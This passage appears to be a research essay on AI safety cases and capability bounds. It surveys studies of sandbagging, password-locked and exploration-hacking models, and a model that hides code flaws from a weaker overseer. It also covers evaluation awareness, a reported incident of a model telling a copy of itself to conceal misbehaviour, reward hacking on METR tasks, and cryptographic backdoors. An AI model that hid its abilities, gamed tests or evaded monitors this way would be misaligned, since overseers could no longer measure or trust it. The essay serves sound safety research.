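- Would it get the opportunity, given the access controls and monitoring?

Delaney and colleagues expect inability arguments, which claim that a system lacks the means to cause harm, to fail first. They therefore want evidence on all three questions, so that a developer still has some protection if those arguments fail. They also ask developers to give the strongest counterarguments to their own conclusions and to explain any evidence they leave out. If new information seriously undermines a safety case, the developer should replace it within 14 days.

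Under the proposed standard, using a model internally should not create meaningfully more risk than the AI systems and other tools already available to the public. This relative risk is easier to judge than absolute risk, but the standard has the same weakness that Lee and colleagues found in many safety cases, where developers don't establish how safe the baseline is. If each new model is slightly riskier than the last and then becomes the next baseline, developers never have to justify the total increase in any single report. Delaney and colleagues suggest quarterly reports to catch small changes that add up between releases, but these don't solve the problem of a rising baseline.

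California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already require part of this. Developers must describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, partly to show how its practices meet the Californian law. OpenAI says the framework covers its released models and also covers some models it uses only internally, for risks from models that evade oversight. Delaney and colleagues note that the two laws require companies to follow their own plans but set no minimum standard for those plans. Under these provisions, a company could comply with a plan that names neither an adversary nor a limit on what the adversary can do.

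## What evidence can show that a system lacks an ability, and for how long

A developer might claim, for example, that its model cannot find and exploit an unknown flaw in a well-defended system without human help. This is a capability bound, an assumed upper limit on what an AI system can do. A safety case depends on it just as a security proof depends on a hardness assumption. The rest of the argument may be sound, but it does not prove the bound.

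### Bounds on machines and bounds on mathematics

Anyone can try to factor a large number, including the designer's competitors and enemies, but a leading AI model usually runs only on its developer's computers, so outsiders test it by invitation. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but it tells readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

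Researchers have worked on factoring for decades, whereas a few teams test a new AI model for some weeks, and a successor often replaces it within months.

If someone breaks a hardness assumption and publishes the solution, anyone can check it. An intelligence agency might keep its method secret, but it would know that the method worked. The first sign that a capability bound has failed may be an incident, and investigators then have to establish whether the model always had the ability, gained it from a new tool or had help from a person.

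Factoring is the same problem it was in 1976, although methods and machines have improved. An AI system changes with every update, so testers often have to apply findings about one model to the next. METR concluded from its tests of GPT-5 that "further incremental development" of similar models was unlikely to let them automate AI research or operate out of control. It then judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step of this kind. People made a similar inference about SIDH when they treated the age of the general isogeny problem as evidence about the narrower problem SIDH relied on.

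The most serious difference is that a model, unlike a number someone is trying to factor, can sometimes detect a test and react to it. That could distort the evidence, which is the model's behaviour during the test.

However, capability bounds have one large advantage over hardness assumptions, because a capability bound concerns a single system that the developer holds, whereas a hardness assumption covers every possible method of solving a problem. The developer can run the model a million times from the same starting point, read its reasoning, examine its internal activity and give it hints. The developer can also train the model directly on the skill and see how quickly the skill appears, a test that has no equivalent for a mathematical problem.

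The value of this advantage depends on elicitation, which means using prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do. Researchers have tested elicitation by hiding abilities in models and then trying to recover them.

### Hiding an ability and getting it back

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, trained language models to solve problems well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password. Because they could check the model's score with the password, they knew how much ability there was to recover.

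On tasks with long answers, such as writing programs or solving mathematics problems, training on a single correct solution often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. In a small artificial task, models locked from the start of their training could also be unlocked, but they needed two to four times as many examples as models locked later.

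The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. When the examples came from a mediocre model, the locked models did better than that model but often fell well short of their own hidden level. Reinforcement learning, in which the trainer scores the model's own attempts instead of showing it correct ones, recovered most of the hidden ability in programming. It did worse in mathematics, where the locked model's initial answers were so poor that it rarely produced a correct one to reward.

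Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that elicitation may be unreliable when a model's hidden abilities exceed those of the people who would write the examples. This problem applies to claims that a model cannot design a novel weapon or a new kind of cyberattack, because nobody has a correct example to show the model.

### Testers who don't know which models are hiding something

Greenblatt and colleagues knew that every model they worked on was hiding something. Real testers don't know whether a model is hiding anything, so the UK's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) and its partners ran a blind version, reported in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Sandbagging means that a model conceals its true capabilities. One team prepared five models, of which two underperformed on some tests and three were honest. A second team had to work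 out which were which.

In the first phase, the testers had 160 person-hours. They read the models' answers, tried many prompts and used probes, which are simple detectors trained on a model's internal activity. They classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and were confident about releasing only Cedar, which was underperforming across most of the tests.

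Cedar's mistakes looked natural because the first team had trained it to imitate a real weaker model. The honest models looked suspicious for irrelevant reasons. One switched between languages, and another used too many double negatives, which also set off the probes. A third was a copy of a small model that the testers already trusted, padded with extra layers that did nothing, so it did worse than they expected for its apparent size. The probes did point to Cedar, but the testers didn't trust them enough to act on the result. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), other researchers have since found that such probes vary from model to model and transfer poorly between types of deception.

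The testers probably sounded surer than they were, because the scoring rules let them win only if they assigned at least 90% confidence to each sandbagging model.

In the second phase, the testers had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They identified Cedar as a sandbagger because training it on one correct solution from a stronger model restored its performance. They also dropped their suspicion of one honest model, but they no longer identified the other sandbagger, and they ended with two of the five models classified correctly. The same training would have raised that sandbagger's score by 35 percentage points on the one kind of task where it held back, but the testers ran out of time to try it. Training on different tasks didn't restore its performance.

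An honest model also gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been hiding anything. Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguish removing underperformance from detecting it. Removal worked every time with an example from the right task, but detection mostly failed.

To argue that a system lacks an ability, a developer only needs to remove any underperformance. If a score rises after training, the developer doesn't have to know whether the training uncovered an old ability or taught a new one, because the bound has to be above the new score either way. But Taylor and colleagues point out that password locks may be easier to undo than underperformance that comes from a model's own goals. Their study also used only one team of testers and tasks with clear right answers.

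### More stubborn models in 2026

Reinforcement learning strengthens whichever of a model's own attempts score well, so it has nothing to strengthen if the model never makes a good attempt. This gives the model some control over the evidence about its abilities. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to exploit this on chosen tasks. One model passed about 65% of coding tests normally, but about 20% when the task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. Reinforcement learning left the lower figure almost unchanged.

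Training on correct worked examples overcame the resistance. It restored the coding model's performance within about 100 steps, and ten steps were enough for a model that had held back on biology questions. Jang and colleagues also found that a second AI model, reading only the final answers, could usually tell deliberate failure from genuine weakness. Some leading models that nobody had trained to resist reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training, but the researchers think these models were not inclined to act on that reasoning.

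Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, produced a model whose hidden knowledge is much harder to draw out. Its task is to find flaws in computer code for an overseer, a weaker AI model that can usually spot the easy flaws but rarely the hard ones. The model reports the easy flaws and withholds the hard ones, although it often names the hard ones correctly in its private reasoning, which the overseer doesn't see. The table shows the share of hard flaws that three models revealed.

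| How the testers sought the answer | Original model | Password-locked model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 71% | 1% | 0% |
| Ten rounds of questioning by the overseer | 77% | 39% | 0% |
| Training on unrelated conversations | 32% | 31% | 3% |
| Brief training on the overseer's own answers | 24% | 61% | 8% |

Training also damaged the original model, which had no hidden ability, lowering its score from 71% to between 24% and 32%. A low score after training can therefore mean that the ability is still hidden, that it was never there, or that training destroyed it.

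The new model eventually revealed 40% of the hard flaws, after 512 steps of training on unrelated conversations, eight times the standard amount. Slightly more training on the overseer's answers also broke its resistance. Finke and colleagues built the model knowing which methods they would try on it, and they expect that stronger methods may succeed. They cite another 2026 experiment that recovered almost all the hidden performance of password-locked models using only a weaker model to supply examples and judge answers, though nobody had built those models to resist.

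These results support the reply that testers can retrain a system until its abilities show, if they have good examples and train for long enough. In each experiment, enough training of the right kind recovered the ability. But people had installed the resistance to retraining, mostly in models much smaller than the leading ones. In two years, that resistance went from locks that one example could open to a model that resisted several times the standard amount of training. Testers who stopped at the standard amount would have wrongly reported that the new model couldn't find the hard flaws.

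### Tests that a model recognises

A model that does badly only in tests has to recognise them. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, about training two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to act covertly. According to OpenAI, the rate of covert actions in o3 fell from 13% to 0.4%. Over the same training, the share of cases in which the model wrote that it might be in a test rose from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

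The largest rise, from 2% to 20.6%, came in an experimental OpenAI training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. This share counts only cases in which the model wrote that it recognised a test, so it may miss cases in which the model recognised one without writing so.

Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed these remarks from the models' reasoning and less common when they inserted them. Some of the apparent improvement in o3 and o4-mini may therefore have come from the models noticing the test.

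That study shows that a model's belief that it is being tested can change the result. It measured behavior rather than ability, so it doesn't show that any model lowered its own score on a capability test. The belief also became more common during training for ability, which every developer does. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, found a similar increase in o3 and newer OpenAI models across varied settings.

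METR also observed substantial reasoning about the evaluation in GPT-5.6 Sol. It learned of incidents inside OpenAI, including one in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt behaviour. It would worry more if a later model showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

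### Behaviour that no efficient tester can find

Retraining and inspection have a limit that follows from cryptography. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a bank that pays another company to train a loan-approval program. The company wants a backdoor, a hidden way to get any application approved by changing it slightly.

Their first construction works on any classifier $h$. The company adds a check for a digital signature in the least significant digits of the input, such as the last digits of the requested amount:

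$$\tilde h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the opposite of } h(x) & \text{if those digits are a valid signature on the rest of } x,\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a tester who can only submit applications and see the decisions finds an application on which $\tilde h$ and $h$ differ. That application contains a valid signature that the tester produced without the signing key, which is a forgery. Finding such an application is therefore infeasible if forging signatures is. This is the same kind of reduction as the proof for ElGamal, except that here the adversary is the trainer and the proof protects the adversary's secret from the testers.

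The same technique would hide an ability. If $h$ is a weak model and a valid signature switches on a strong one, every tester without the key sees only the weak model's behavior, whatever prompts they try. But a tester who could read the program might notice the signature check.

The second construction also withstands inspection. It concerns simple learning methods that draw many random numbers and then fit a classifier on top of them. The company follows the agreed method on the bank's own data, except that it hides a pattern in the random numbers. Even if the bank examines the finished classifier, the training data and the random numbers, it cannot tell the classifier from an honestly trained one unless it can solve Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

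The theorem assumes a trainer who sets out to deceive, holds a secret key and controls at least the random numbers. The proof about full inspection covers particular simple methods, not the training of large language models. Neither suggests that ordinary training by an honest developer would produce such a mechanism by accident, or that a model could install one in itself.

It may be possible to prevent or remove a backdoor even if nobody can find it. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers for training, demand proof that the training was done correctly, or add noise to inputs, though each remedy has weaknesses. A little extra training may not remove the backdoor, because they show that backdoors based on digital signatures can survive it.

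The theorem does rule out a general test that certifies any model from any trainer. Outsiders who vouch for a model must therefore include its trainers and their training process in their trusted base.

What an attacker can hide in a model depends on their access to training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) considers an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If ordinary training on those examples produces a model that follows the attacker's secret rule, a defender who collects equally many labelled examples can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If a rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attacker can't install it this way. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both failed.

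Kaneko's defender needs examples of inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour. Testers looking for a hidden ability usually have no such examples, because nobody has yet seen the model use it. Kaneko also says that his result concerns recovering the rule and doesn't help find out whether a backdoor exists.

### Three readings of one model

A model with no hidden abilities can still be hard to measure. METR reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

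The time horizon depends on what METR does with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success treats finding the answers as solving the task. Discarding these attempts leaves no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Long tasks were already scarce. Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's collection are meant to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*.

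METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's own figures and on the assumption that progress would continue at about its usual pace.

### How long a margin lasts

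If abilities grow at a steady rate, it's possible to work out how long a margin of safety will last. Suppose the model's measured ability is $a$, the dangerous level is $m$ times higher, and ability doubles every $d$ months. After $t$ months, ability has grown to $a \cdot 2^{t/d}$, which reaches $ma$ when

$$t = d \log_2 m.$$

A fourfold margin covers two doublings, so it lasts eight months if ability doubles every four months. That is close to the rates that the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic reported in May and June 2026. METR's January estimate for the period since 2024 was faster, at 89 days per doubling, which would make the same margin last about six months. Each further doubling of the margin adds only one doubling time, so a factor of 16 lasts between 12 and 16 months at these rates.

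The same formula gives much longer periods in cryptography. If attackers' computing power doubled every two years, a margin of $2^{40}$ would last 80 years, and a designer can get that margin by choosing a longer key. An AI developer has no key to lengthen, but it can limit what the model can do or make the harm harder to cause, for example by repairing software flaws before release.

The calculation assumes that the starting measurement is right. Suppose a developer had taken 11.3 hours as the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and set the dangerous level at 45 hours, about four times higher. The upper end of METR's confidence interval, 40 hours, would leave almost no margin. If the reading of 270 hours were correct, the model would already have been at six times the dangerous level when it was tested. The highest reading is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of more than four and a half doublings.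 At four months per doubling, that is about 18 months of progress, more than twice the eight months the margin was supposed to last.

It also assumes that the ability being measured is the one that matters. METR's horizons come from software tasks, and nobody knows how a doubling of the horizon on those tasks relates to skill at designing a pathogen or deceiving an overseer.

The doubling times describe progress across successive leading models. A model with fixed weights doesn't double in ability every four months, although better tools and prompts can make it more capable. The formula therefore overstates how quickly a bound on one unchanged model becomes outdated. It fits better when the bound covers a series of models, as METR's did for further development of GPT-5.

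Even within a series of models, progress comes in jumps with each release, so one new model can use up several months of margin in a day. The margin also starts to shrink when testers take the measurement, so if testing, review and publication take two months, an eight-month margin has six months left when the results are published.
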